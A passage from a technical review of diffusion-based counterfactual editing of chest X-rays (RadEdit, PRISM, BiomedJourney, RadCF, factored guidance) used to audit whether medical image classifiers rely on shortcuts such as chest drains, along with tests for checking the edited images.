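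X-rays are harder to edit with a text prompt than photographs. Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE on chest X-rays with prompts they wrote themselves, and found that it moved the borders of the lungs and could remove devices along with the disease. Adjusting settings such as the guidance weight didn't solve the problem. Their own generator had been trained on X-rays, so a lack of medical images doesn't fully explain the problem.

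### Masks for what to change and what to keep

A mask marks a region of the image with ones and the rest with zeros. DiffEdit, an earlier method, computes a single mask from the difference between the old and new prompts and changes only what lies inside it. For pneumothorax, its masks matched hand-drawn outlines poorly, scoring 18.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect overlap, and they often included the chest drain. Drawing the mask by hand fixes this, but DiffEdit still can't change the image outside the mask. When Pérez-García and colleagues used it to add a patch of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) beside the heart, this limitation left a dark gap along the mask's edge.

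RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask marks where the change should happen, and the keep mask marks what must stay as it was. Everything else may adjust a little to fit. To remove a pneumothorax but leave the drain, for example, the team outlined the pneumothorax as the edit mask and the drain as the keep mask. The prompt was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which is how radiologists commonly describe a normal chest X-ray. The algorithm then has five steps:

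1. Invert the scan. The program uses the noising formula to make a noisy copy *x̂*ₜ of the scan for every step, with fresh, independent noise each time. It then computes the correction *z*ₜ that would take the generator exactly from one copy to the next: *z*ₜ = (*x̂*ₜ₋₁ − *μ̂*ₜ) / *σ*ₜ. Here *μ̂*ₜ is the generator's prediction for the next image before any noise is added, and *σ*ₜ is the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The program stores all the copies and corrections. This is called DDPM inversion.
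2. Start from the noisiest copy, *x̂*_T. Estimate the noise with and without the editing prompt, and combine the two with the guidance formula. RadEdit uses a weight of 15.
3. Use the guided estimate inside the edit mask and the unprompted estimate everywhere else: *ε*ₜ = *m*_edit · *ε̂* + (1 − *m*_edit) · *ε*_uncond.
4. Move to the next, less noisy image *x*ₜ₋₁, adding the stored correction *σ*ₜ*z*ₜ so that the result stays close to the original scan.
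5. Inside the keep mask, overwrite the result with the stored copy: *x*ₜ₋₁ ← *m*_keep · *x̂*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *m*_keep) · *x*ₜ₋₁. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

Because of the third step, the prompt only has to describe the region being edited. Without it, a prompt for a normal X-ray would push the whole image, including the drain, towards normal. The fifth step restores the drain throughout the process instead of pasting it back at the end, so the generator draws the lung around a drain that is already there.

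Where the two masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because it is applied last, so a drain that crosses the pocket of air is kept, along with a narrow strip of the original image around it. The method therefore assumes that the feature to change and the feature to keep are mostly in different places. It also operates on the compressed grid, where one cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, so even the protected region is reconstructed rather than copied exactly.

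Pérez-García and colleagues tested how much each component contributes. They added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) to healthy X-rays and had a separate model outline the lungs. They then compared its outlines with the original ones, again on a scale where 100 is perfect overlap. Unedited X-rays scored 95.5.

| | DDIM inversion | DDPM inversion |
|---|---|---|
| **LANCE, no masks** | 78.9 | 80.1 |
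| **RadEdit, with masks** | 86.2 | 93.9 |

Masks help with either kind of inversion, but the better inversion makes little difference without masks. The test covers one disease and only the lung borders, so it doesn't show how well RadEdit preserves other features.

The masks are also the main practical obstacle. CANDID-PTX is unusual in having outlines of both pneumothoraces and drains, and even these often missed the edges, so the team had to widen them slightly. For COVID-19, the team had only boxes around the affected areas, so it used those as masks and kept everything outside them unchanged. Training the generator also took 487,680 X-rays from three collections and 48 V100 graphics cards, although others can reuse it. The generator can edit X-rays from hospitals that were not in its training data, but the edited images tend to take on the look of the training images. The masks reduced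 this effect to minor artefacts.

### Training the generator for medical edits

Without hand-drawn masks, the generator has to infer what the prompt refers to. A general-purpose generator cannot do this for X-rays. In *BiomedJourney*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023) prompted the standard Stable Diffusion to generate X-rays showing particular diseases, and a disease classifier identified the intended disease no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

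The usual solution is to fine-tune the model on medical images. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford. CheXpert has yes-or-no labels instead of written descriptions, so a short program turned the labels into captions such as "Chest X-ray showing Cardiomegaly, Support Devices". The team trained only the denoising network, not the autoencoder or the text encoder, which converts the caption into numbers. To edit a scan, PRISM runs it back towards noise and regenerates it with a new caption.

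PRISM can remove wires, tubes and pacemakers at 512 × 512 pixels without a mask, which an earlier classifier-guided method failed to do. In one example, PRISM removed cables across a dark area near the arm and left the bone intact. In another, it replaced an artificial shoulder joint with plausible anatomy. PRISM's edits also changed the images less, with an average pixel difference of 0.031 against 0.091 for the earlier method. Kumar and colleagues report that PRISM's edits also moved a classifier's output further, but that comparison is weak because they used a different classifier for each method.

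The shoulder joint also illustrates a limitation. CheXpert has a single label for all support devices, so a prompt to remove devices applies to everything the generator has learned to associate with that label. An auditor who wants to remove the drain and leave the pacemaker needs either more specific captions or a mask. Some edits also lost small corner text or made the patient look more female.

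Gu and colleagues trained BiomedJourney on pairs of X-rays of the same patient taken at different times. GPT-4 described what had changed in each pair, based on the two reports, and the generator learned to produce the later X-ray from the earlier one and this description. The generator receives the earlier X-ray as an input at every step, so it doesn't need inversion.

Suitable pairs are scarce. The team had 9,354 for training, and a generator trained on these alone produced many false structures. They therefore trained the generator first on 69,846 single X-rays with their reports, using a plain grey image in place of the earlier scan, and then on the pairs. The two stages took 36 and 23 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. Aligning the two X-rays in each pair helped the generator preserve the patient's characteristics. The training images were 256 × 256 pixels, and larger generated images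 had duplicate ribs.

The BiomedJourney paper compares its model with RoentGen, which generates X-rays from text alone. The two were about equally good at showing the requested disease (AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80). But when another model estimated the patient's age from the generated images, its estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the true age for BiomedJourney and 0.29 for RoentGen. This large advantage is unsurprising, since RoentGen doesn't use the original scan.

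Real pairs have a drawback for a shortcut audit, though, because the generator learns to reproduce the whole difference between the visits, including any changes that the description leaves out. For example, a patient whose pneumothorax has cleared up may also have had a drain put in or taken out between the two X-rays. BiomedJourney seems better suited to showing how a disease might progress than to separating the disease from its treatment.

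### Setting variables instead of writing prompts

A mask cannot specify a change that affects the whole image, such as a change of view. Radiographers usually take a chest X-ray with the beam passing through a standing patient from back to front (the PA view), but often from front to back (AP) if the patient is too ill to stand. The AP view makes the heart look larger and changes the position of the shoulder blades, so there is no single region to outline. The same is true of age, which affects the bones, heart and large vessels. Text is a poor substitute for a mask here because reports often omit the view and the patient's age or mix them with other facts.

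Causal counterfactual inference replaces the text with a list of variables. It treats the image *x* as the output of a function, *x* = *f*(*u*, *pa*). The "parents", *pa*, are the named variables that influence the image, such as view, sex, age and whether there is fluid around the lung (an effusion). The noise *u* stands for everything else that makes this X-ray look as it does, including the patient's individual anatomy. An edit then takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

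1. Infer the noise from the actual image and the actual values of the variables: *u* = *f*⁻¹(*x*, *pa*).
2. Set the variable of interest to its new value and leave the others alone, which gives *pa*′.
3. Regenerate the image from the same noise and the new values: *x*′ = *f*(*u*, *pa*′).

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) implemented this with a diffusion model in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, using DDIM inversion for the first step. The procedure resembles LANCE, with a list of values instead of a caption. Rasal and colleagues stress that the inversion must use the image's actual values, which some earlier diffusion methods left out. Otherwise the noise has to encode the original view, say PA, which conflicts with the instruction to generate an AP view. They also add a second, more compact code for the image's high-level features, which stays fixed during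 generation and helps preserve the patient's identity.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues describe RadCF, which adapts existing generators to this scheme instead of training new ones. For one version, they bypassed the text encoder of RadEdit's generator and supplied numbers computed from the variables, in the same format as the encoder's output. Each category, such as "AP" or "female", has its own learned code, and a linear formula converts the age. They trained the generator on labelled X-rays with the usual noise-prediction objective, keeping the original weights frozen and adjusting only the new codes and a small correction to the weights (low-rank adaptation).

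The adapted generator can make edits that RadEdit cannot make with its masks, but not reliably. Xing and colleagues tested it on 1,000 X-rays using attribute checkers, which are classifiers that detect whether an edit changed the target feature and left the others alone. They compared the generator with RadCF's base model, which was trained on 223,414 CheXpert X-rays. They adapted both that model and its autoencoder to the new data.

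| Requested change | RadEdit's generator, adapted | RadCF's own model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| View | 60% successful | 99% successful |
| Sex | 55% successful | 87% successful |
| Effusion | 68% successful | 57% successful |
| Age | Off by 19 years on average | Off by 12 years on average |

The original RadEdit, used with a mask, succeeded in 57% of its effusion edits but preserved the rest of the image better than the adapted version. RadCF's base model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from image to noise along a straight line. The model can follow that direction to infer the noise, then reverse it to regenerate the image. The two adapted generators differ in architecture, training data and whether the autoencoder was adapted, so it is unclear from the table which of these differences explains the gap.

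Adaptation needs much less data than training from scratch. With about 5,000 labelled X-rays from the new hospital, RadCF's adapted model changed the view successfully 99% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. Adaptation can also add new variables. The team added one for medical devices, using a Brazilian collection with device labels but no masks. Because the labels were noisy, they first discarded every image on which a device classifier was less than 85% confident. After adaptation, 73% of the device edits succeeded.

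The first step, inferring the noise, remains imperfect. Ideally, the inferred noise contains no trace of the variables, but when Xing and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the variables from it, the AUC was 0.57 for effusion and 0.97 for view. The method also assumes that no unlisted factor influences both the variables and the image, and the team concedes that real data probably violate this assumption. For instance, if drains aren't listed, an edit that removes an effusion may also remove the drain.

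An auditor should also choose the causal question carefully. Patients with a large effusion are less mobile, so they are more likely to have an AP X-ray. If the model includes that link, asking for an effusion may also change the view, as it did in 307 of 1,500 test cases. The result is a reasonable estimate of how the X-ray would have looked if the patient had been ill, but it can't show whether a classifier relies on the view. To test that, the auditor should change the view and hold the effusion fixed, which RadCF also allows.

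### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the suspected shortcut has a specific location in the image and on which annotations already exist. All of these methods need a generator trained on the relevant type of scan.

| Method | Masks and labels | Training and hardware | Edits it allows | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise and denoise | None | None beyond the generator | Loosely controlled changes anywhere | A quick look at what a generator can draw |
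| Inversion with a changed caption (LANCE) | A caption or report for each image | None beyond the generator, but extra computing for each image | Anything a caption can describe | Photographs, or early exploration with scans |
| Edit and keep masks (RadEdit) | Outlines of the target and of anything to protect, for each image | 48 V100 cards to train the generator, none to reuse it | Adding or removing something in one place | Separating a disease from a device when outlines exist |
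| Fine-tuning on labels written as captions (PRISM) | Yes-or-no labels for training, no masks | Fine-tuning of the denoising network, or the published weights | Adding or removing labelled diseases, or devices as a group, at 512 × 512 | Removing devices when nobody has outlined them |
| Training on pairs of scans (BiomedJourney) | Two scans and two reports per patient | Eight A100 cards for 59 hours | Described changes in a disease, at 256 × 256 | Showing a disease getting better or worse |
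| Structured variables (RadCF) | A label for every variable, on roughly 5,000 images or more, no masks | Four graphics cards to train the base model, then a lighter adaptation (the team used H100s) | View, sex, age and any labelled finding or device, at 256 × 256 | Features that affect the whole image |

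## Whether the generator has learned the same shortcut

Most generators in these audits were trained on the same kind of hospital archives as the classifiers, often on the same public collections. A generator can therefore learn the same link between drains and collapsed lungs, and its edits may then mislead the auditor about the classifier.

### Why a generator links drains to collapsed lungs

A diffusion model is trained only to estimate noise accurately. About 80% of the pneumothorax images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined showed a drain, and RadEdit's generator was trained partly on the same collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the noise is too heavy to tell whether a pneumothorax image contains a drain, the estimate with the lowest expected error is weighted towards a drain being present. The generator therefore learns drains as part of the appearance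 of these pneumothoraces, even if the captions don't mention them. The captions for the NIH images couldn't mention drains, because Pérez-García and colleagues made them from labels that cover diseases but not devices.

The association between pneumothorax and chest drains accurately reflects hospital data, so someone who wants a typical X-ray of a pneumothorax should often get one with a drain. The association becomes a problem only when the tester wants to change the pneumothorax and nothing else. It also works in reverse. Radiologists presumably seldom write "No acute cardiopulmonary process" about a patient with a tube in the chest, so a prompt with that phrase makes both drains and disease less likely to appear in the image.

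Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't solve this problem. RadEdit's generator was trained on three large datasets, and Pérez-García and colleagues found that it had still picked up some of their biases. Pooling can dilute a quirk of one hospital, such as an unusual marker on the film, but drains and pneumothorax still appear together in the pooled data because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains.

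Guidance makes the association stronger. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes guided generation as sampling images with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*|*x*)ʷ, where *x* is the image, *c* the prompt and *w* the guidance weight. If two X-rays differ only in a drain, and a normal report is twice as likely for the one without it, a weight of 1 doubles the odds of the drain-free version. A weight of 3 multiplies them by 8, and a weight of 15, which RadEdit uses, by 32,768. The real effect should be much smaller, because generators follow the formula only loosely and an edit starts from a scan that does contain the drain.

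### How collateral changes distort an audit

The average change in the classifier's score after an edit has several sources:

*Δ*_observed = *Δ*_target + Σⱼ *q*ⱼ · *Δ*ⱼ + *Δ*_artefact

The first term, *Δ*_target, is the effect of changing the target feature alone, which is what the auditor wants to know. Each collateral change *j* contributes its effect, *Δ*ⱼ, multiplied by *q*ⱼ, the share of edited images in which it occurs. The last term covers flaws that correspond to no medical feature, such as blurred texture or a visible seam. The formula assumes that the effects add up, which won't hold exactly if, for example, a classifier responds to a drain only when the lung also looks abnormal.

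The classifier's scores give the auditor only the total, which can be misleading. In an invented example, a sound classifier responds to the trapped air, and another relies mostly on the drain. Both give an average score of 0.90 to a set of X-rays that show a pneumothorax and a drain.

| Edit and classifier | Target feature | Collateral change | Artefacts | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
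| Remove the drain, sound classifier | 0 | 0.6 × −0.70 = −0.42 | −0.02 | −0.44 |
| Remove the pneumothorax, drain-reliant classifier | −0.05 | 0.8 × −0.80 = −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.71 |
| Remove the pneumothorax, sound classifier | −0.70 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | −0.02 | −0.72 |

In the first row, the auditor removes the drain to test whether the classifier relies on it. The edit also erases the pneumothorax in 60% of the images, and the sound classifier correctly lowers its score for those. The average score falls by 0.44, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the drain.

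In the other two rows, the auditor removes the pneumothorax and means to leave the drain. A sound classifier's score should fall, while a drain-reliant classifier's score should stay high. But the prompt also removes the drain in 80% of the images, so the two scores fall by almost the same amount. This is the more dangerous error, because the drain-reliant classifier passes the audit. If the drain had stayed in every image, that classifier's score would have fallen by only 0.07, against 0.72 for the sound one.

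The damage to the test depends on how often the collateral change occurs. If the edit removed the drain in 40% of the images instead of 80%, the drain-reliant classifier's score would fall by an average of 0.39, and the two classifiers would be easy to tell apart. Plotting the score change for each image also helps. In the second row, the score falls by 0.87 in the images that lost their drains but by only 0.07 in the 20% that kept them. An auditor would see two separate groups in the plot and could open some images from each to find out why.

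A collateral change does no harm if the classifier ignores it, as in the third row. But the auditor can't assume that the classifier ignores the drain, because that is what the audit is meant to test.

### Evidence from edited X-rays

Pérez-García and colleagues tested LANCE, which edits images without masks. When prompted for a normal X-ray, it removed a drain along with the pneumothorax in one example. In a COVID-19 example, it removed the marker for the patient's left or right side along with the signs of disease. Both images also lost contrast. The team reports seeing many such artefacts but gives no count, so the trial doesn't show how often prompt-only editing fails in this way.

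The lost marker probably has a different cause from the lost drain, since markers aren't part of the treatment for COVID-19. The COVID-19 images came from BIMCV, which wasn't in the generator's training data. The classifier's negative examples came from MIMIC-CXR, one of the three collections used to train the generator. Only MIMIC-CXR had captions taken from radiologists' own sentences, so the generator may associate the phrase "No acute cardiopulmonary process" with that hospital's images as well as with healthy lungs. If so, editing a COVID-19 scan without a mask makes it look less like a BIMCV image and more like a MIMIC-CXR one. A classifier that recognises only the source would then give the scan a lower score, and the auditor would mistake this for a response to the disease. This explanation is an inference from the training data, and a few example images can't confirm it.

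DiffEdit shows more directly what a generator associates with a word, because it builds its mask from the difference a change of prompt makes. Pérez-García and colleagues chose X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain. They split the summary of each report into a part about the pneumothorax and a part about the drain, then replaced only the first part with "No pneumothorax". The new prompt still described the drain, yet the masks often covered it.

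The low overlap score mentioned earlier, 18.4 out of 100, comes from this test. It is a Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the mask and the hand-drawn outline, divided by the sum of their areas. Choosing the best settings for each image separately raised the score to 33.8, but this requires the hand-drawn outline that the automatic mask is supposed to replace. Mentioning the drain in the prompt isn't enough to protect it, though drains don't account for all of the error, since the masks also missed parts of the pneumothorax.

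Other medical generators have learned similar associations. Kumar and colleagues' generator removed pacemakers when prompted for a heart of normal size, and RoentMod's images can show diseases that often occur with the requested one. Good estimates of how often such changes happen are hard to find.

Xing and colleagues report rates for edits that add or remove an effusion in 1,000 NIH X-rays. They used attribute checkers to identify what else the edits changed.

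| Method | Effusion changed as requested | Apparent view kept | Apparent sex kept | Error in apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, text prompt only | 78% | 75% | 68% | 15 years |
| RadEdit, with a mask | 57% | 99.5% | 97% | 7 years |
| RadEdit's generator, adapted to structured variables | 68% | 100% | 98% | 5 years |

The first row comes from SDXL, a general-purpose version of Stable Diffusion, and Xing and colleagues describe no medical training for it. A model with little or no training on X-rays probably redraws much of the chest whenever the prompt changes. When the team had it reproduce the X-rays without any edit, the results were very close to the originals, so the damage came from the edit and not from compressing and restoring the image. The comparison is good evidence that text alone controls such a generator poorly, but it doesn't show whether a medical generator learns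 shortcuts from hospital data.

SDXL had the highest success rate for the effusion, but it also changed the patient's apparent sex in a third of the images. An auditor who checked only the effusion would have preferred SDXL.

RadCF is better suited to looking for learned associations because its base model was trained on X-rays. In the Brazilian collection, the device checker's reading changed after 21% of the effusion edits, but much of this change may be checker error. The reading changed even more often after edits to the patient's age (22%), the patient's sex (27%) or the X-ray view (33%), and there is no reason to expect a sex edit to remove a pacemaker. The checker was also weak on PA images (AUC 0.74), which make up 70% of the collection.

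In the NIH results, changing the view with RadCF altered the effusion reading in 27% of images, compared with 19% for changing sex and 17% for changing age. RadCF may have learned that patients with effusions are more likely to have an AP X-ray. However, the team used separate effusion checkers for AP and PA images, so changing the view also switched the checker, which could explain the higher rate.

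### When one guidance weight strengthens everything

Editing one attribute can also change others that are unrelated to it in the training data. A generator with structured variables receives a full description of the patient, including the attributes that should stay the same. To add an effusion to the X-ray of a Black woman, for example, the tester might supply "effusion, female, Black". Guidance multiplies the influence of this whole description by a single weight, so a high weight produces a clearer effusion but also exaggerates the signs of the patient's sex and race. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

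Their remedy, factored guidance, divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight:

*ε̂* = *ε*_uncond + Σₘ *w*ₘ · (*ε*ₘ − *ε*_uncond)

Here *ε*_uncond is the noise estimate without any description, and *ε*ₘ is the estimate when all attributes outside group *m* are blanked out. With a single group, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. For a counterfactual edit, the team uses two groups, one for the target and anything it causes, and one for everything that should stay the same. If the effusion shifts the estimate for a pixel by 0.05 and the patient's sex shifts it by 0.02, ordinary guidance with a weight of 3 turns these shifts into 0.15 and 0.06. Factored guidance with weights of 3 and 1.2 gives 0.15 and 0.024.

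Factored guidance works on a trained generator without further training, provided that each attribute has its own place in the input. It needs three noise estimates per step instead of two. Training uses only full or entirely blank descriptions, so the partly blank ones in factored guidance differ slightly from the training inputs, although the team noticed no systematic artefacts from this.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by race. The correlations between effusion, sex and race in the data were small, at most about 0.15 in absolute value. They changed the effusion status and measured how well attribute checkers recognised each attribute in the edited images. For sex and race, which should have stayed the same, a large rise in AUC is a sign of amplification.

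| Guidance | Effusion (target) | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight of 1 | 0.808 | 0.946 | 0.783 |
| Single weight of 3 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| Factored, 3 for effusion and 1.2 for the rest | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.793 |

With a single guidance weight of 3, the race checker reached an AUC of 0.938 on the edited X-rays, compared with 0.864 on real ones. The two figures come from different sets of images, but the edits appear to have made race easier to recognise than it is in real X-rays. Factored guidance removed nearly all of this effect and changed the effusion slightly more reliably. It also preserved the patient better. When the team reversed each edit and compared the result with the original, the average pixel error was 0.154, compared with 0.244 for the single weight.

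The paper's summary understates the problem. It reports an average change of 5.3 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) in the other attributes under the single weight, but 5.3 is the change for sex alone. The AUC for race rose by 15.5 points, so the average is 10.4.

The team's mammogram experiment is closer to a shortcut audit. Some mammograms show circular skin markers, which are almost uncorrelated with breast density (−0.04). When the team changed the density with a single weight of 3, the marker checker's AUC rose from 0.929 to 0.982, and extra circles appeared in an example image. An auditor testing how a classifier responds to density would also have been adding markers. With factored guidance, the AUC was 0.916, below the original 0.929, so the markers became slightly harder to recognise.

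That small drop depends on weights the auditor has to choose. With a weight of 2.5 for density and 1.0 for the markers, the marker checker's AUC fell by 3.4 points. Raising the marker weight to 1.2 reduced the drop to 0.7 points, but raising it to 2.5 brought the amplification back. Xia and colleagues chose these weights by trial, and an auditor should expect to do the same for a new generator.

Amplification can also come from how a generator was trained. Xia and colleagues trace the term to Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), who observed the effect in generators after predictor-based fine-tuning. In this second round of training, a frozen classifier scores each edited image, and the generator adjusts until the classifier's output matches the requested attributes. If the match covers every attribute, including those that should stay the same, training favours images that show all of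 them unmistakably. Changing the guidance weight can't fix this because the generator has learned to exaggerate the attributes.

Fine-tuning of this kind can also pass the predictor's own shortcuts to the generator. *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that edits CT images of heart arteries by changing the area of one structure at a time. The team first fine-tuned it with a network that estimates each area directly from the image. When the target was soft (non-calcified) plaque, this reduced the error in the plaque's area from 17.3 to 14.6 mm², but it raised the error in the area of the artery's open channel, which should have stayed the same, from 5.8 to 12.6 mm². The team suspects that the network had learned spurious correlations. When they replaced it with one that outlines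 each structure and calculates the area from the outline, the errors fell to 10.3 mm² for the plaque and 6.3 mm² for the channel.

The harm is not inevitable, since direct estimation also reduced the errors for the untouched structures in the same study's chest X-rays. But in Xing and colleagues' comparison on NIH X-rays, a generator fine-tuned against five classifiers changed the effusion in 99% of images and the patient's apparent sex in 23%, compared with 66% and 3% for RadCF. The two generators also differ in architecture, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. An auditor should still find out whether a generator was fine-tuned against a classifier, and on what data. If that classifier relied on drains, the generator could learn to draw a drain when asked for a pneumothorax.

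### What each remedy needs to know about the shortcut

Most available remedies protect only features that someone has already identified. They differ in how much the auditor has to know about those features.

To protect a drain with a keep mask, the auditor must suspect that drains matter and have an outline of the drain in every image. A mask based on the location of the disease requires less. In their COVID-19 experiment, Pérez-García and colleagues used boxes around the diseased areas and kept everything outside them unchanged. They needed to know where the disease was, but not which features the classifier might be using instead. This mask protects side markers, text, devices and anything else outside the boxes, including features nobody has thought of.

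A mask with a hard border can leave visible artefacts around the edit, and it doesn't stop the generator from changing a shortcut inside the box, such as a drain that crosses the pocket of air. Pérez-García and colleagues concede that no generative editing method can completely rule out unwanted changes, but they expect masks to remain necessary even as the methods improve.

Structured variables don't require a location, but the suspected feature must be on the list of variables and have a label for each training image. Rasal and colleagues point out that text alone is often too imprecise for counterfactuals, and structured variables provide the needed precision for the listed features. In Xing and colleagues' comparison, the version of RadEdit's generator with structured variables preserved view, sex and age at least as well as RadEdit did with a mask. Its list included those three features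 but not drains, so an edit to the effusion could still have removed drains, and the comparison didn't measure whether it did.

Factored guidance needs the same list and labels, plus a decision about which attributes the edit should affect. If drains aren't listed, it may make the problem worse, because anything the generator associates with a pneumothorax gets the same high weight as the pneumothorax itself.

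Listing the drain has limited benefit. The method assumes that the groups are independent once the noisy image is known, and Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. Drains and pneumothoraces are clearly entangled, so they would share a weight, as they do in ordinary guidance. The auditor could still ask for "no pneumothorax, drain present", but would lose the benefit of separate weights. The medical experiments don't test how well the method works in this case, because their attributes were almost unrelated.

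In the same paper's experiment with photographs of faces, the labels for "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33. With factored weights of 3 and 1.2, changing a person's apparent age reduced the AUC for sex by 5.7 points, and changing sex reduced the AUC for age by 3.9 points. The same edits changed the AUC for smiling by only 0.8 points. The method seems to have had the most trouble with the two related attributes, and the link between drains and pneumothorax is likely to be much stronger.

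The last option is to remove the association from the generator's training data, so that drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax. This addresses the cause, but it requires a drain label for every image and enough examples of the rare combinations. In the invented set of 2,000 X-rays from the first section, 80 images show a pneumothorax without a drain and 20 show a drain without a pneumothorax. Discarding images until half of each group has a drain would leave 160 with a pneumothorax and 40 without, a tenth of the original number. Repeating the rare images instead would keep the set large, but the generator would train on the same 20 patients repeatedly and might memorise them. RadEdit's generator trained on 487,680 X-rays, and a balanced set of that size would have to come from a much larger archive.

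## Checking the edited images before using them

None of these remedies rules out collateral changes, so an auditor should test a sample of edited images before relying on them. The tests range from a few minutes of computing to hours of specialists' time, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and drop a generator that fails.

### The edit that changes nothing

The auditor passes real scans through the generator without requesting any change, then compares the classifier's scores before and after. The scores should be nearly the same. If they aren't, the generator is leaving traces that the classifier responds to, and the edited images will probably contain the same traces.

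The test works best in two stages. The auditor first compresses and reconstructs each scan with the autoencoder alone, then runs the whole editing procedure with the original caption or values. If the classifier's scores change in the first stage, the autoencoder is causing the change, and a better prompt won't prevent it.

A network can pick up differences in a copy that looks perfect to a person. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) reports that autoencoders from latent diffusion models leave distortions that classifiers can detect. For example, reconstructing a simple black-and-white drawing with these autoencoders added many new colours.

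Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*. They trained some classifiers on original medical images and others on copies made by five autoencoders, using chest X-rays, skin photographs, CT scans and heart ultrasound. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well, with at least one exception. On chest X-rays, training on copies from the medical autoencoder MedVAE reduced balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) from 0.263 to 0.205. An auditor still has to run the test, because the classifiers trained on copies could adapt to any distortions during training, which a classifier under audit can't do.

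The test should use scans from the hospital the audit covers. When Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to the NIH X-rays but left its autoencoder unchanged, RadCF reproduced unedited scans with large errors around the lungs. They measured the difference from the original scans with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal activations of a neural network and is 0 for identical images. The typical value was 0.092, and it fell to 0.015 when they adapted the autoencoder too. On X-rays from CheXpert, the dataset the generator was originally trained on, adapting the autoencoder made almost no difference (0.024 without and 0.025 with).

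A generator with a guidance weight above 1 exaggerates even an unchanged description, so it shouldn't be expected to return the original scan. Xia and colleagues consider this kind of measurement ill-defined for guided generation and don't report it. An auditor can still run the test at the guidance weight planned for the audit and use the change in score as a baseline for the real edits.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

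*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three rules that hold in every causal model into measurements. It treats the generator as a function *f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa*\*) of an image *x*, its actual values *pa* (such as "effusion, female, PA view") and the requested values *pa*\*. The distance *d* between two images is here the average difference in pixel brightness. The examples in the table are invented, and the first two use a four-pixel image with brightness 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.

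| Measure | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa*)) | Requesting the values the image already has returns the same image | The patient has an effusion and the tester requests an effusion. The pixels come back as 0.21, 0.40, 0.58 and 0.80, a distance of 0.0075 |
| Reversibility: *d*(*x*, *f*(*f*(*x*, *pa*, *pa*\*), *pa*\*, *pa*)) | Making an edit and then undoing it returns the same image | The tester removes the effusion and puts it back. The pixels come back as 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, a distance of 0.0375 |
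| Effectiveness: agreement between the edited image's attributes and *pa*\* | The edited image shows the requested values | The tester removes the effusion from 100 X-rays. An attribute checker finds no effusion in 83 of them, a success rate of 83% |

Composition is the same as the unaltered-image test, except that it uses a distance between images instead of the classifier's score. The auditor needs both tests because a tiny difference in pixels can greatly change the score.

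Running an image through the generator repeatedly without requesting a change makes small faults easier to see. Monteiro and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured by computer. The distance between one generator's output and the original image grew from 5.98 after one pass to 17.36 after ten. A version that did not use the original scored 19.04, so little of the original image was left after ten passes.

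None of the three measures is much use alone. For example, a generator that returns every image unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility, but in the digit experiment its effectiveness at changing the digit was 10.5%, about the same as guessing. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point and concludes that the measures can't show which of two generators is better unless one does clearly better on all three.

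A single measure can be misleading. In Xing and colleagues' comparison of effusion edits, SDXL had a composition distance of 0.015, better than the 0.027 of RadEdit with a mask, even though SDXL often changed the patient's apparent sex. The problem did show up in the reversibility distance, which was 0.488 for SDXL and 0.107 for RadEdit.

However, reversibility can miss the collateral change that matters most here. If an edit removes the drain along with the pneumothorax, and the reverse edit puts both back in the same place, the distance will be small. A good edit can also score badly. A large effusion hides the lower part of the lung, so the generator has to fill in that part when it removes the fluid, then fill in the fluid when it reverses the edit. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that with real data it is hard to know whether an edit should be reversible.

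Measuring effectiveness can reveal an unwanted link between two features if the auditor also measures the features that should have stayed the same. Monteiro and colleagues trained a generator on digits with random colours, and again on digits whose colour depended on the digit. They then changed the digit and measured the error in the colour, which should not have changed. The error was 1.3% of the colour scale after training on random colours and 10.7% after training on digit-dependent colours.

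*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also suggests comparing the result of making several edits one at a time with the result of making them all at once. This check needs no attribute checker. If changing the view and then the patient's age gives a different X-ray from changing both together, the two edits are interfering with each other.

### Scoring the edit against the prompt

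For edits made with a text prompt, an auditor can check, as LANCE does, whether the image changed in the same direction as the text. Pérez-García and colleagues did this with BioViL-T, a counterpart of CLIP trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. It turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The editing score is the cosine of the angle between two changes:

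*S* = (Δ*I* · Δ*T*) / (‖Δ*I*‖ ‖Δ*T*‖)

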